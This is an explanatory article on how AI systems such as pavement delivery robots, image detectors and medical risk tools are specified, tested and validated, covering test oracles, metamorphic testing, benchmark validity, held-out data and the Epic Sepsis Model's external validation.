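# Testing and validating AI systems, and why it is hard to know when to trust them

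## What testing, validation and trust mean

Engineers, regulators and buyers use testing and validation to find out whether a system works well enough to rely on. This is harder for artificial intelligence (AI) than it was for earlier machines, because much of an AI system's behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. A part of a system that gets its behaviour from training is called a learned component. Driver-assistance systems, medical image readers, warehouse robots and chatbots all depend on learned components, and somebody has to decide whether the evidence for each system is good enough for its intended use.

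England is approaching a decision of this sort about delivery robots, wheeled boxes that carry groceries and takeaway meals along the pavement. They already run in several British cities under local trials, but their legal status is unclear because the Highways Act 1835 keeps "carriages" off pavements. Eastern Eye's *England moves closer to legalising delivery robots for retailers* reports that ministers plan to give the robots their own legal category after a public consultation, and that Starship Technologies, the main operator, hopes to deploy more than 10,000 across England. Interia GeekWeek's Polish article *Z drogi śledzie, robot jedzie. Na chodnikach może się zrobić tłoczno* gives the top speed under discussion as 4 miles an hour, a little above walking pace. Business Matters' *Living Streets calls for ban on delivery robots as trials spread* (2026) reports that the walking charity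 Living Streets has called for an outright ban as London, Stockton-on-Tees and Nottingham join the trials.

If the law changes, an operator would have to show a council several things before the council let its robots onto a particular high street. The robots would have to stop for people, including a toddler who steps out of a doorway and a blind man whose cane reaches the robot before he does. They would also have to leave room for a wheelchair at a dropped kerb. They would have to do all this in rain, at dusk and on the morning when every household's bins are out. The operator would also have to show that the software it installs next month is no worse than the software it tested.

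### Turning the claim into something checkable

A specification is a statement of what a system must and must not do, precise enough to check. "The robot halts at least half a metre short of any person in its path" is roughly precise enough, while "The robot is safe" is not. Verification means checking that the robot meets its written specification. Validation means checking that it does what its users and surroundings need, in the conditions where people will use it. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a National Academies report by a committee of American engineers and computer scientists, gives the traditional summary that verification checks whether the builders built the system correctly, and validation checks whether they built the right system.

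A robot can pass verification and fail validation. On a narrow pavement, it may stop half a metre from a wheelchair user, exactly as specified, and block her way. Something like this seems to happen. Ardy Kassakhian, a councillor in Glendale, California, says in MyJoyOnline's *'We had to get out of the way'* that he watched a "stand-off" between a delivery robot and an elderly person. Buyers often make the opposite error. Robotics Through Science Fiction's *testing* notes that customers tend to rely on demonstrations, which can show that a robot does what they wanted but do not verify that it works correctly. A demonstration is also weak validation, because it covers only the conditions on that day.

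Both kinds of check need a test oracle, which is whatever decides whether an output was correct. A bump sensor may be enough to detect whether the robot hit anything. But someone has to watch the footage to judge whether it gave way properly, and two people may disagree. Engineers have several ways of building an oracle for such cases, but all of them involve judgement.

A system's operating domain is the set of places, conditions and uses for which someone claims that it works. A company might claim, for example, that its delivery robot works on certain streets, below a certain speed and when there is no snow. Inside or outside that domain, the robot may encounter distribution shift, a difference between the cases used to train or test it and those it encounters in use. The National Academies attribute distribution shift to gaps in the training data, training in simulation, and changes in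 the mix of cases that make once-rare situations common. Hot 105's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?* describes robots that still smash into glass bus shelters and get stuck in snow as companies bring them to new cities such as Vancouver. The article does not give a technical cause, but one would expect these failures from a perception system trained on few examples of snow or glass street furniture.

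Finally, the operator needs numbers. A failure rate is the number of failures per unit of exposure, such as a mile, an hour or a task. Starship's figure of more than 2 million British deliveries since 2018, which Interia GeekWeek repeats, is exposure only. To get a rate from it one would need a count of failures, and before that an agreed idea of what a failure is. (Does a stand-off count?)

Even a test with no failures leaves the true failure rate uncertain. A robot that fails once in every 500 road crossings on average would still complete a trial of 1,000 crossings without failure about one time in seven. Statisticians express this uncertainty with a confidence interval, a range computed from test results by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated tests. If the chance of failure at each crossing is p, the chance of n crossings without failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting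 this equal to 0.05 gives p of roughly 3/n, so a 95 per cent interval after 1,000 crossings without failure runs from zero to about 3 in 1,000. For a hypothetical fleet of 10,000 robots each making ten crossings a day, the top of that range would mean about 300 failures a day.

The calculation also assumes that the crossings in the trial resemble later ones, but often they don't. In pilots described in Streetsblog SF's *pedestrian delivery robots have a lot of the same challenges as pedestrians* (2022), nobody reported a significant conflict between robots and pedestrians. Larco, a researcher quoted in the article, suspected this was because each city had fewer than ten robots and some of their usual routes had hardly any pedestrians. He expected the discussion to be different in a crowded city.

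### How conventional software earns confidence

Aviation, rail and nuclear engineers faced the same problem long before machine learning, and they developed a process to deal with it. Standards codify that process, including IEC 61508 for programmable safety systems in general, ISO 26262 for road vehicles and DO-178C for aircraft software. The National Academies describe the usual process as a V. Engineers work down the left side from hazards to requirements to design to code, then work up the right side, testing each level against the one opposite it.

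The robot's emergency stop is a good example because a programmer can write it by hand. An analyst lists a hazard, such as the robot pinning someone's foot, and derives the requirement that the controller cut power to the motors within 50 milliseconds of the bumper switch closing. The team then traces the requirement to particular lines of code and particular tests. By tracing in both directions, the team can find requirements that have no test and code that shouldn't be there because no requirement calls for it.

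Engineers measure coverage, meaning which parts of the code their tests have run, to find untested branches such as one for "wheel speed below zero". Under DO-178C, tests of the most critical aircraft software must show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. Engineers also analyse parts in isolation. They can study the stop function without the route planner, ask how it might fail and what would follow, and assign it a share of the total risk allowed for the system. IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels with increasingly strict demands. The National Academies suggest traffic lights as an example of the lowest level and the flight controls of a fly-by-wire aircraft as an example of the highest. With change control, when someone shortens the limit from 50 milliseconds to 40, the team can look up which requirements and tests depend on that number and rerun those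 tests.

None of this proves the absence of faults, and the specification itself may be wrong. ISO 21448, for example, covers cases where a vehicle works exactly as its designers intended but meets a situation it can't handle. Still, the process gives engineers a finite list of places to look, and aviation's safety record is good. In 2022 the fatality risk on commercial jets was 0.11 per million flights. The National Academies estimate that at this rate a person could fly every day for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident. Software assurance is only one of the reasons for this record.

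### What a learned component removes

The part of the robot that finds pedestrians in camera images is a neural network, a long chain of multiplications and additions whose millions of numerical settings come out of training. It has no line of code for "pedestrian". Engineers can still write the requirement "detect every person within ten metres", but nobody knows how to break it down into checkable statements about pixels. According to the National Academies, the specification of a learned component is in effect its set of training examples, which is always incomplete because nobody can collect every possible input. Engineers therefore cannot trace a requirement to specific code in the network. They can trace it to data instead, such as a required number of images of wheelchairs or of images taken at night, which is useful but much looser.

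Code coverage is not a useful measure of testing for a typical image network, because the network runs the same arithmetic on every picture. A single photograph of an empty street exercises nearly every line of code. Testers have to cover the possible inputs instead, and there are far too many to try. Even for small greyscale images, 200 pixels by 200 with 256 shades, there are 256^40,000 possibilities, a number more than 96,000 digits long. Nearly all of these are static that no camera will ever record, but nobody can specify exactly which images make up the rest.

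Engineers test a sample of inputs and infer how the system will behave on those in between. For example, if a network detects pedestrians in red and blue coats, they may infer that it will also detect one in a purple coat. The National Academies call the assumption behind this inference smoothness, and warn that some learning algorithms have difficulty meeting it. The tests do not guarantee how the network will behave on untested inputs. In a well-known demonstration with AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, a change too small for a person to notice changed the label for an image from "school bus" to "ostrich". Hand-written software can also treat similar inputs very differently, but it does so at branches in the code, which a tester can find by reading it.

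Learned components can still be analysed in isolation, but only in part. Engineers can measure a pedestrian detector's error rate by itself, but they cannot guarantee that its list of pedestrians is right, so every component downstream has to cope with wrong input. Safeguards have the same weakness. A robot that should refuse to run in fog needs a component that recognises fog, and if that component is also learned, it will sometimes be wrong.

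Change control suffers most, because retraining can shift every numerical setting at once. An engineer who adds 5,000 pictures of snow to the training data cannot list the behaviours that will change, and so cannot say which old test results are still valid. Yet the National Academies also conclude that a system on open streets needs continual retraining, because it will keep encountering situations its makers did not foresee.

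The National Academies compare an error rate of 5 per cent on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with the failure rate of less than one in a billion that current practice requires of critical subsystems. They call the gap essentially impossible to close by statistical learning alone. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, calls for a rate of about one failure in 100 million hours of operation and judges this out of reach for AI components today. The National Academies' comparison is rough, because mislabelling one photograph is not the same as a subsystem failing. A robot sees the same pedestrian in many successive frames and can slow down when the detector's output is uncertain, so the whole system can be a good deal safer than its least reliable part.

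It can also be safer for reasons unrelated to the detector. The City of Boston asks that sidewalk robots go not much faster than 5 miles an hour and weigh at most 150 pounds with their cargo. Robots in Jersey City weigh up to 55 pounds and reach 5 miles an hour, according to NJDOT BPRC, New Jersey's resource centre for cycling and walking. At that weight and speed, a robot has about 62 joules of kinetic energy, roughly the same as an adult strolling. A council can check both limits with a scale and a stopwatch, though they do little to protect someone who trips over the robot.

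### Opacity, randomness and open streets

People who explain why AI is hard to test often treat several difficulties as one. Sifakis, for example, calls AI systems opaque, empirical and unpredictable all at once. Robotics Through Science Fiction calls AI "non-deterministic" but explains the word to mean that the system is too complex for anyone to model every state, which is a different property. It helps to separate these difficulties because they have different remedies.

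Opacity means that people cannot tell why a system produced an output by examining its internals. An engineer can inspect every setting in a network but will not find the place where detection of people with umbrellas goes wrong. Better tools for explaining networks would help with this, but the street would be just as complex.

When a system's outputs are random, the same input can produce different results on different runs. Chatbots often work this way because their software picks each word partly by chance. Testers can account for this by running the same test many times and counting how often each result occurs. A die is easy to characterise in this way, even though each roll is random.

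In an open environment, new things keep turning up even within the operating domain, such as a new type of scooter, a street party or a cow. Failures there need not come from the learned component. A robot running a short, fully readable program that halts for any object taller than 20 centimetres will still run over a guide rope strung at ankle height. The remedies are to narrow the domain, watch for novelty and keep the robot slow.

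A pedestrian detector usually has almost no randomness. Once training ends and the company freezes the settings, the network is a fixed function, and the same image on the same hardware will normally give the same answer every time. This makes a failure easy to reproduce, but the next one is still hard to find, because the number of possible inputs has 96,000 digits and the robot's camera will almost never record the same image twice. A deterministic detector can therefore look erratic on the street. The operator would learn nothing new by repeating the same test, as they could with a random system.

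### Trust, and what would justify it

Trust is an attitude that people hold, while trustworthiness is the degree to which a system, or the body behind it, deserves to be relied on. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the expectation that an agent will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. The review distinguishes trust from reliance, which is behaviour. For example, a retailer may trust delivery robots and still send a van because the van is cheaper.

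Trust is calibrated when it matches a system's trustworthiness. Lee and See call too much trust overtrust and too little distrust. They link overtrust to misuse, Parasuraman and Riley's (1997) term for relying on automation too much, and distrust to disuse, their term for neglecting automation that would have helped. As an example of misuse, Lee and See describe the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours until they ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and lost the benefit.

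Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse to false alarms. For example, a supervisor might watch robots from a control room, with one crossing in 1,000 needing her help. If an alarm sounds in 99 per cent of those cases and in 5 per cent of the others, she will get about 51 alarms over 1,000 crossings, about 50 of them false, and will probably start to ignore them. Both papers are mainly about people like her, who can choose whether to use the machine. The pedestrian cannot switch the robot off, and he bears the risk of a decision that an operator and a council made. That makes it more important that their trust, and not only his, is well founded.

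Lee and See sort the grounds for trust in a machine into its performance, the process by which it works, and the purpose for which its designers built it. Tests provide evidence of performance, but opacity hides much of the process, and evidence of purpose depends on the company. All three give only estimates of trustworthiness. In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) built a chatbot that subtracts an estimate of its own trustworthiness from an estimate of the user's trust and flags overtrust when the difference passes a threshold. They stress that the software never measures either quantity directly, so the calibration can be no better than the estimates. Similarly, a council with a file of test results has only estimates to judge by.

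For engineering, then, the most important form of the thesis is that weak validation makes well-founded trust hard to reach. If the tests provide little evidence of how the robot will behave on a given street, nobody can tell whether a given level of trust is too high or too low. Someone may arrive at the right level by luck, but they could not justify it. The thesis is about this justification, so whether it holds depends on what the methods of testing can establish.

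The claim that weak validation *causes* public distrust is a separate one, about psychology and politics, and it could be false even if the thesis about justification is true. People can trust what nobody has tested well, as experiments on overtrust and surveys of opinion can help to show. They can also trust on grounds other than test results. Lee and See note that people trust engineers because of the education and regulation behind the profession, without knowing anything about the individual. And people can object to a machine that works. Some of the opposition to delivery robots fits the causal claim. MyJoyOnline reported that a Chicago resident, John Roberts, had collected about 4,400 signatures for a suspension until safety tests take place, and Living Streets complains in *My pavements are not for sale* that roll-outs are starting before the government has run trials of the risks.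 In Glendale, though, Kassakhian was also worried about jobs, access to the pavement, and the fact that no one had asked the city's permission, and a better pedestrian detector would not have resolved the last of these.

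## Stating what the system must do and where

Before testing a delivery robot, engineers have to decide what would count as a failure. They list the hazards and derive requirements from them. The National Academies add two steps in between, which are estimating how likely and how serious each hazard is and choosing safeguards. Each requirement also needs a test oracle, a way to tell whether the system's behavior meets it. For a learned component, finding one is often the hardest part.

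### Hazards and the operating domain

An analyst's list for the robot might begin with hitting a pedestrian, tripping someone who has not seen it, blocking a wheelchair user, and stopping halfway across a road. The last is easy to leave out because stopping seems safe. Carmakers have the same problem with automatic emergency brakes. In *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) work through an example from ISO 21448 in which the hazardous behaviour is unnecessary braking, because a car behind may hit the vehicle or people inside it may fall. Under the standard, analysts can set a hazardous behaviour aside only if each hazard it leads to is controllable in general or harmless, and a rear-end collision is neither.

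A requirement to stop for pedestrians needs a companion requirement that limits needless stops. The two conflict because tuning a detector to miss fewer people usually makes the robot stop for more shop-window mannequins.

The operator then defines the operating domain, for example named streets with pavements at least 1.5 metres wide, at speeds up to 4 miles an hour, with no snow on the ground. The National Academies suggest dividing the domain into a catalogue of scenarios that together cover all of it, so that engineers can demand lower error rates where a mistake would do more harm. Six kinds of weather, four levels of light, five types of pavement and eight kinds of pavement user already produce 960 entries. Even a trial of 1,000 crossings, spread evenly, would test each entry only about once.

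Some boundaries are numerical, and a single number may not suit the whole domain. *When and How Severely* (2026) examines how much sensor noise an AI driving planner can tolerate before its behaviour becomes unacceptable. A single noise limit was stricter than necessary in four of the six scenarios. The paper proposes a separate limit for each scenario. It also proposes a cap on the share of severe outcomes, because two disturbances with the same average error can differ in how often they cause such outcomes. The separate limits help only if the software identifies the scenario correctly.

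Robots also leave their domain, for example when fog arrives in the middle of a delivery. Betschinske and colleagues note that under ISO 21448 analysts look for hazards outside the domain as well as inside it. The National Academies advise engineers to build a detector by collecting examples of every kind of departure and training a classifier on them. The engineers then have to choose a threshold, and a stricter one catches more departures but also strands more robots that are still inside the domain.

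### "Stop for pedestrians"

A test team would have to settle many more details before it could score even one run against the requirement that the robot halt at least half a metre short of any person in its path, although the requirement looks precise.

The distance at which the detector must find a person depends on the robot's speed. Suppose the robot takes 0.3 seconds to react and then brakes at a = 2 metres per second squared. From a speed of v, it travels 0.3v + v²/2a before stopping, which is about 1.3 metres at 4 miles an hour and about half a metre at 2. With the half-metre gap added, the detector has to find a standing person 1.8 metres away at 4 miles an hour. Someone walking towards the robot at 1.4 metres a second covers another 1.7 metres while it reacts and brakes, which raises the required distance to 3.5 metres. At that speed, a detector that finds people reliably only up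 to 2 metres away is adequate for people standing still but not for people walking towards the robot.

The walker may also keep going until she is 20 centimetres from the stationary robot. That counts as a failure if the requirement is about the gap, but not if it is about the robot's movement. A team that records only the gap will attribute the walker's approach to the robot.

The team has to decide when the requirement starts to apply to a partly hidden person. A toddler behind an advertising board may show only the top of her head until she steps out one metre in front of the robot. At 4 miles an hour the robot cannot stop in one metre, however good its detector is. If the requirement covers people only once half their body is visible, the team will score the collision as unavoidable. If it covers anyone who could be behind the board, the same collision is a failure of speed control, because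 the robot should have slowed down earlier. The second requirement protects toddlers better, but a robot that follows it will barely move on a street full of boards.

The team must also decide whether a woman pushing a bicycle counts as a pedestrian. If the people who labelled the test images marked her as a "cyclist" and the team scores only "pedestrian", a robot that never detects her can still get full marks. If the team does count her as a pedestrian, it still has to decide whether to treat the bicycle as part of her, because a robot that stops half a metre from her hip may already have touched her front wheel.

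A testable version might be that the robot must not move towards any person within half a metre, or towards anything the person is pushing, carrying or riding, and that near hiding places it must go slowly enough to stop within the distance it can see. This still doesn't specify the permitted failure rate. The National Academies suggest having several teams write the requirements independently and treating good agreement between them as a sign that the requirements are valid. A disagreement about the bicycle, for example, would reveal a gap in the requirements before a robot is used on the street.

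### Scenarios that nobody has listed

A team can do all this carefully and still miss something. ISO 21448, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022), deals with the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning the absence of unreasonable risk from gaps in a system's specification or performance. A gap does harm when a triggering condition, such as low sun on a wet pavement, exposes it. The standard covers series-production road vehicles, so a pavement robot probably falls outside it, but the method still applies.

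ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether the system handles them safely. For the robot, an adult crossing its path in daylight is known and safe. Glass bus shelters are known and unsafe until someone finds a remedy. A man in a carnival costume is unknown and safe, because nobody thought to test that case but the robot would stop for him. Developers deal with known unsafe scenarios by changing the system's design or restricting its use, and then verifying the result. They look for unknown unsafe scenarios by exploring real roads and running long fleet tests.

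Nobody can list the unknown unsafe scenarios in advance, since a scenario on a list is no longer unknown. In practice, nobody knows how many scenarios the list is missing. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) covers research on generating such scenarios deliberately, but finding more of them does not show how many are left.

The National Academies describe a similar problem with components that should raise an alarm at unfamiliar input. Once engineers have collected unfamiliar examples, they will usually want to train on them, which makes the examples familiar. They can hold some back to measure how often the alarm works. But that measurement is reliable only if future surprises resemble the ones the engineers anticipated, and nobody can check that before the system is in use.

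Developers can set a limit on how often failures happen from all causes combined, which ISO calls an acceptance criterion. In the emergency-brake example, needless braking must be no more frequent than rear-end collisions caused by human drivers. If a country's vehicles travel M kilometres a year and have A such collisions, human drivers average one per M/A kilometres. With invented figures of 500 billion kilometres and 100,000 collisions, the brake could act needlessly at most once in 5 million kilometres. This limit covers causes nobody has imagined, because every event counts towards it, whatever the trigger. But developers then have to drive far enough to check it. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed methods for reducing the driving and found none that could fully replace it. A council would probably also struggle to find a human benchmark for pavements, where few people report a bump.

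### Finding a test oracle

A tester can work out the right answer for a program that adds up a bill, but for many AI outputs nobody can state the right answer in advance, or not without unreasonable effort. This is called the oracle problem. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft specification on testing AI that went back to committee in October 2025, gives self-driving cars as an example. Developers have tested them mostly among human drivers. As self-driving cars multiply, the traffic around them will change, and it may be hard to know what result a test should give. *DeepTest* (2017), which presents an early tool for testing steering networks, observes that a detailed specification of correct driving would essentially recreate the logic of a human driver.

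The usual oracle is a person, such as an annotator who draws a box around each pedestrian in a picture and labels it. The National Academies warn that annotators sometimes leave boxes out, put them in the wrong place or give them the wrong label. More careful work reduces these mistakes, but some disagreement comes from the question itself. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had experts answer a fixed set of questions about research papers and gave 46 of the papers to two reviewers. Average agreement was 0.524, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a question with two possible answers, that means the reviewers gave the same answer about 76 per cent of the time.

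A majority vote among annotators gives a single answer but hides this kind of disagreement. Bean and colleagues recommend scoring methods that keep it visible.

Testers can find faults without labels by running several systems on the same input and looking for disagreement. *DeepTest* describes an earlier tool, DeepXplore, that searches for inputs on which several networks give inconsistent outputs. If two detectors disagree about whether there is a person in the picture, at least one of them is wrong, and testers can record a fault without knowing which. Agreement is much weaker evidence, because three detectors trained on the same photographs, hardly any of which show wheelchairs, may all miss a wheelchair user.

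Metamorphic testing needs only one system. The tester changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, then checks for that effect. *DeepRoad* (2018) illustrates the idea with a program that computes sines. A tester may not know the sine of 1.7, but knows that the sine of −1.7 must be the same number with the opposite sign. The required connection between the two outputs is called a metamorphic relation.

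*DeepTest* contains a relation that works well, which is that adding artificial rain to a road photograph should not change the steering much. To define "much", the researchers allowed the squared steering error on a rainy picture to reach λ times the network's average squared error on the original pictures. With λ set to 5, three networks from a public self-driving competition exceeded this limit 741 times. The researchers checked these cases by eye and judged only 23 to be false alarms.

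The relation found real faults, but their number depends heavily on λ, falling from 6,133 at λ = 1 to 63 at λ = 10. Choosing λ is a decision about the specification, like choosing the half-metre gap. The formula also measures error against a human-supplied steering angle for the original picture, so this form of metamorphic testing still needs human labels, though it gets more tests out of each one.

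The same relation no longer holds when a tester rotates the picture far enough. A tilt of a few degrees imitates a slightly crooked camera, so the steering should hardly change. At 30 degrees, the right steering depends on what is in the picture, so a large change may be correct. The researchers had to filter out such cases to avoid reporting faults that were not there.

Relations about other road users need similar care. In *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025), one relation requires a car avoiding an obstacle to steer the same way after testers add other actors to the scene. That is reasonable if the new actor is a car two lanes away, but not if it is a child standing where the car was about to swerve. *AutoMT* (2025) extracts relations from traffic rules automatically, but the researchers still had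 three experts rate whether each relation matched its rule.

A system can satisfy a valid relation and still behave incorrectly, as *MarMot* (2023) points out. For example, a sine program that always returns zero satisfies the sign rule, and a pedestrian detector that never reports anyone passes every rain test.

### What a test can refute

Sifakis argues that because neural networks are opaque, engineers can validate them only by testing, which can reveal defects but cannot prove that there are none. He concludes that engineers can refute but not verify an AI system's behavioural properties, meaning those that can be defined from its inputs and outputs. For conventional systems, engineers can sometimes verify such properties by analysing a mathematical model of the system.

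Sifakis adds that testers cannot rely on hard cases either. A system that copes with the worst conditions may still fail in milder ones, although engineers often assume otherwise. He cites simulations of four open autopilots in which success in a difficult situation did not guarantee success in an easier one with fewer obstacles. Even if the robot got through a crowded market flawlessly, it might still fail to pass one man on an empty street.

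The partial oracles support him on verification, since neither agreement between detectors nor an intact rain relation proves much. But they also make refutation less conclusive than he suggests, because a test can refute a property only by means of an oracle, and the oracle may be wrong. The 741 violations in rain would have been 63 with a looser tolerance, and a violation after a 30-degree rotation might not refute anything.

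His claim, "can only be refuted", is also right for absolute properties, such as "never drives into a person", but too strong for the acceptance criteria that developers actually use, which permit some rate of failure. Enough representative driving can support a claim about a rate at a stated level of confidence, though it cannot prove it. Engineers can also prove some narrow properties of small networks mathematically.

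Sifakis also distinguishes technical systems, for which a mathematical rule defines the correct output, from non-technical ones, whose outputs someone has to interpret. He counts chess programs and autopilots as technical and language models as non-technical. He says that testers can check a language model's answer about the capital of France unambiguously, but that evaluations of whether its answers are fair or unbiased have no objective value.

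Sifakis seems right that criteria for language are usually less objective, since no instrument can check fairness the way a tape measure can check half a metre. But the difference seems to depend more on the requirement than on the type of system. "Stop for pedestrians" took several judgement calls before anyone could measure it, and *DeepTest* notes that a road picture usually has no single correct steering angle. Sifakis's own definition classes systems with sensory inputs as non-technical, which would seem to include an autopilot that works from camera images. Code written by a language model, meanwhile, either passes a set of tests or does not. Even for fairness, "no objective value" goes too far. If 90 of 100 raters from different backgrounds call an answer biased, a company has learned something about how the public will receive it.

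### Whether a test measures what its name says

An exact score can still mislead if nobody knows what it measures. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, and people usually quote the result under a name such as "reasoning" or "safety". Construct validity is how well the score supports a claim about that named quality. Psychologists developed the idea for traits they could not measure directly, such as personality. A "pedestrian safety score" for the robot would have poor construct validity if the test pictures showed only adults in daylight, even if every label were correct.

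Bean and colleagues reviewed how language-model benchmarks define what they measure and how they test it. They used keywords, automated screening and expert reading to narrow 46,114 papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 to 445 that introduced a benchmark or substantially changed one. About 78 per cent of these papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were for contested concepts, such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 81 per cent used exact matching for at least part of the score. Only 16 per cent of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. About 53 per cent presented evidence that the benchmark measured what it claimed to measure.

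These figures cover benchmarks from before 2025 and exclude those that companies release without peer review. The percentages are also less reliable than they look, because most papers had a single main reviewer and reviewers agreed only modestly on the 46 papers that had two.

GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems from 2021, is the review's worked example. It is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning, and a model scores a point when its final answer matches exactly. But a model can lose the point by misreading the story or making an arithmetic mistake, and can win it because similar problems appeared in its training data. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid as a measure of grade-school maths, but ask for more clarity when people treat the result as evidence of logical reasoning.

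Borrowed exams can distort results in another way. AIME, an American mathematics competition, does not allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A good score is therefore weak evidence that a system can solve problems with awkward numbers.

Researchers can also check construct validity statistically. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) takes two criteria from measurement theory. Convergent validity requires that models that do well on one benchmark of mathematical reasoning tend to do well on others. Discriminant validity requires that those scores be less closely related to scores for different abilities. This is probably harder to show for language models, because if newer models are better at nearly everything, a maths benchmark will correlate with a translation benchmark too. A high maths score then shows mainly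 that the model is strong overall, which is less than a buyer who needs it for mathematics would infer from the benchmark's name.

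## Measuring performance on data the system has not seen

Once a team has decided what counts as a correct output, it can measure how often the system produces one. A system that has memorised its training examples can score perfectly on them and still fail on new ones, so the team needs held-out data, which it keeps out of training and uses only to measure performance.

### Split, train, freeze, test

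Suppose a team has 10,000 labelled chest X-rays and wants to train a network to detect pneumonia. It first sets aside 1,000 of them at random. It trains the network on 8,000 of the others and uses the remaining 1,000 to compare versions and choose settings. Machine-learning researchers call these 1,000 the validation set, which has little to do with validation as engineers use the word. Once the team has chosen a version, it freezes the system, including the score at which the system raises an alarm. It then runs the system once on the images it first set aside and reports the result with a confidence interval.

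If the network is right on 950 of the 1,000 images, its measured accuracy is p = 0.95. The standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of images, which gives 0.0069 here. A 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 1.4 percentage points, on either side, so the team would report 95 per cent accuracy with an interval from 93.6 to 96.4. With only 100 images and the same accuracy, the margin would be 4.3 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many images.

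The interval accounts only for chance in which images were included in the test. Like the interval for the delivery robot's road crossings, it assumes that future cases resemble the tested ones. If the 10,000 images came from one hospital, the result applies to more patients at that hospital, on the same scanners. The National Academies note that traditional machine learning has assumed a single, unchanging distribution of inputs, and that its algorithms and theory break down when the distribution changes. A second hospital cannot tell from the calculation whether the assumption holds there.

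### From accuracy to alarms

High accuracy can also hide failures that matter to the user. If 2 per cent of patients are ill, a program that never flags anyone is right 98 per cent of the time but misses every ill patient. Testers therefore report sensitivity, the share of ill patients the program flags, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it does not flag.

Suppose a detector with 90 per cent sensitivity and 90 per cent specificity is used on 1,000 patients, of whom 20 are ill. It flags 18 of the ill patients and 98 of the 980 healthy ones, so only 18 of its 116 alarms are right, a little over 15 per cent. This share is called the positive predictive value, and it depends heavily on how common the illness is. Developers sometimes test on equal numbers of ill and healthy people because it is a convenient way to include enough ill ones. In such a test, 90 per cent of the same detector's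 alarms would be right. A hospital that bought the detector because of that figure would get far more false alarms than it expected, even though the test contained no mistake.

Medical researchers often summarise a detector's performance by its area under the curve. This is the probability that the detector gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen ill patient than to a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. It doesn't depend on the risk score at which the hospital sets the alarm to go off, which makes it useful for comparing systems, but a nurse can't use it to work out how many alarms will be false.

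### How a good score can mislead

Leakage happens when test cases, or information about them, get into the training data. If a patient has had two X-rays, a random split may put one in the training set and the other in the test set, and the network can do well on the second by recognising the patient. Keeping all of a patient's X-rays in the same set prevents this. Teams usually discover leakage when they collect fresh cases and the score falls. With a language model, they may also discover it when the model can recite the answer to a test question.

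A team can spoil a test set without any leak by using it too often. Suppose it tests 100 versions of a system, each with a true accuracy of 95 per cent, on the same 1,000 images and publishes the best result. If the versions' mistakes were independent, the best one would score about 96.7 per cent by luck alone. Versions of one system tend to make the same mistakes, so the real effect is probably smaller, but it always inflates the score. The team can detect this only by testing the chosen version on new images.

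An average score can hide poor performance on a subgroup. A pedestrian detector could miss all 50 wheelchair users among 1,000 pedestrians and still find 95 per cent of the people in the test. The weakness shows only if someone scores wheelchair users separately, and even then 50 cases are too few for a precise estimate. If a detector found 45 of them, its score of 90 per cent would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way.

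Shortcuts are harder to spot. If a hospital uses a portable machine to X-ray its sickest patients, a network can learn to recognise the machine rather than the signs of disease. The held-out images contain the same clue, so the network still scores well. The National Academies suggest collecting training data in which such a correlation is absent, if engineers can anticipate it. Tools that highlight the part of an image behind an output can reveal other shortcuts, but using them is slow. Testers can also remove a suspected clue and see how far the score drops.

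The remaining problem is distribution shift, a change in the data caused by, for example, a new scanner or an older population. The usual check is external validation, which tests the system on data from somewhere the developer did not use. If the system scores lower there, something is wrong, but the testers may still have to work out whether the cause is shift, a shortcut or a different definition of the right answer. The best-known case in medicine seems to have involved all three.

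### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs, and about one in three patients who die in American hospitals has it. Early treatment saves lives, but the early signs are vague. Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, released a sepsis warning tool in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The tool used a fairly simple statistical model to calculate a risk score from a patient's record every 15 minutes. According to Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic had built and tested it on 405,000 patient encounters. Epic's documents gave an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83.

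*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the tool on 27,697 adults at the University of Michigan's hospitals. Sepsis occurred in 2,552, or 7 per cent, of their 38,455 hospitalisations between December 2018 and October 2019. The tool's area under the curve was 0.63, with a confidence interval of 0.62 to 0.64. That interval is too narrow for sampling chance to explain the gap from Epic's figures.

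The alarms were worse than a reader would expect from the summary number. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the tool raised an alarm in 6,971 hospitalisations, 18 per cent of the total, and only 12 per cent of those alarms were right. It still missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis, about two-thirds. A warning could have helped most when doctors had not given a patient with sepsis antibiotics in time. The tool flagged 183 such patients, one for every 38 alarms.

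Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check a wide range of patients. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports the company's argument that a higher threshold would suit ward doctors and nurses better. This partly answers the criticism about false alarms, but a higher threshold would have missed even more patients, and the area under the curve doesn't depend on the threshold. Epic also pointed out that the tool would probably have caught those 183 patients. A hospital could reasonably accept 6,971 alarms to catch them, if its staff kept reading the alarms.

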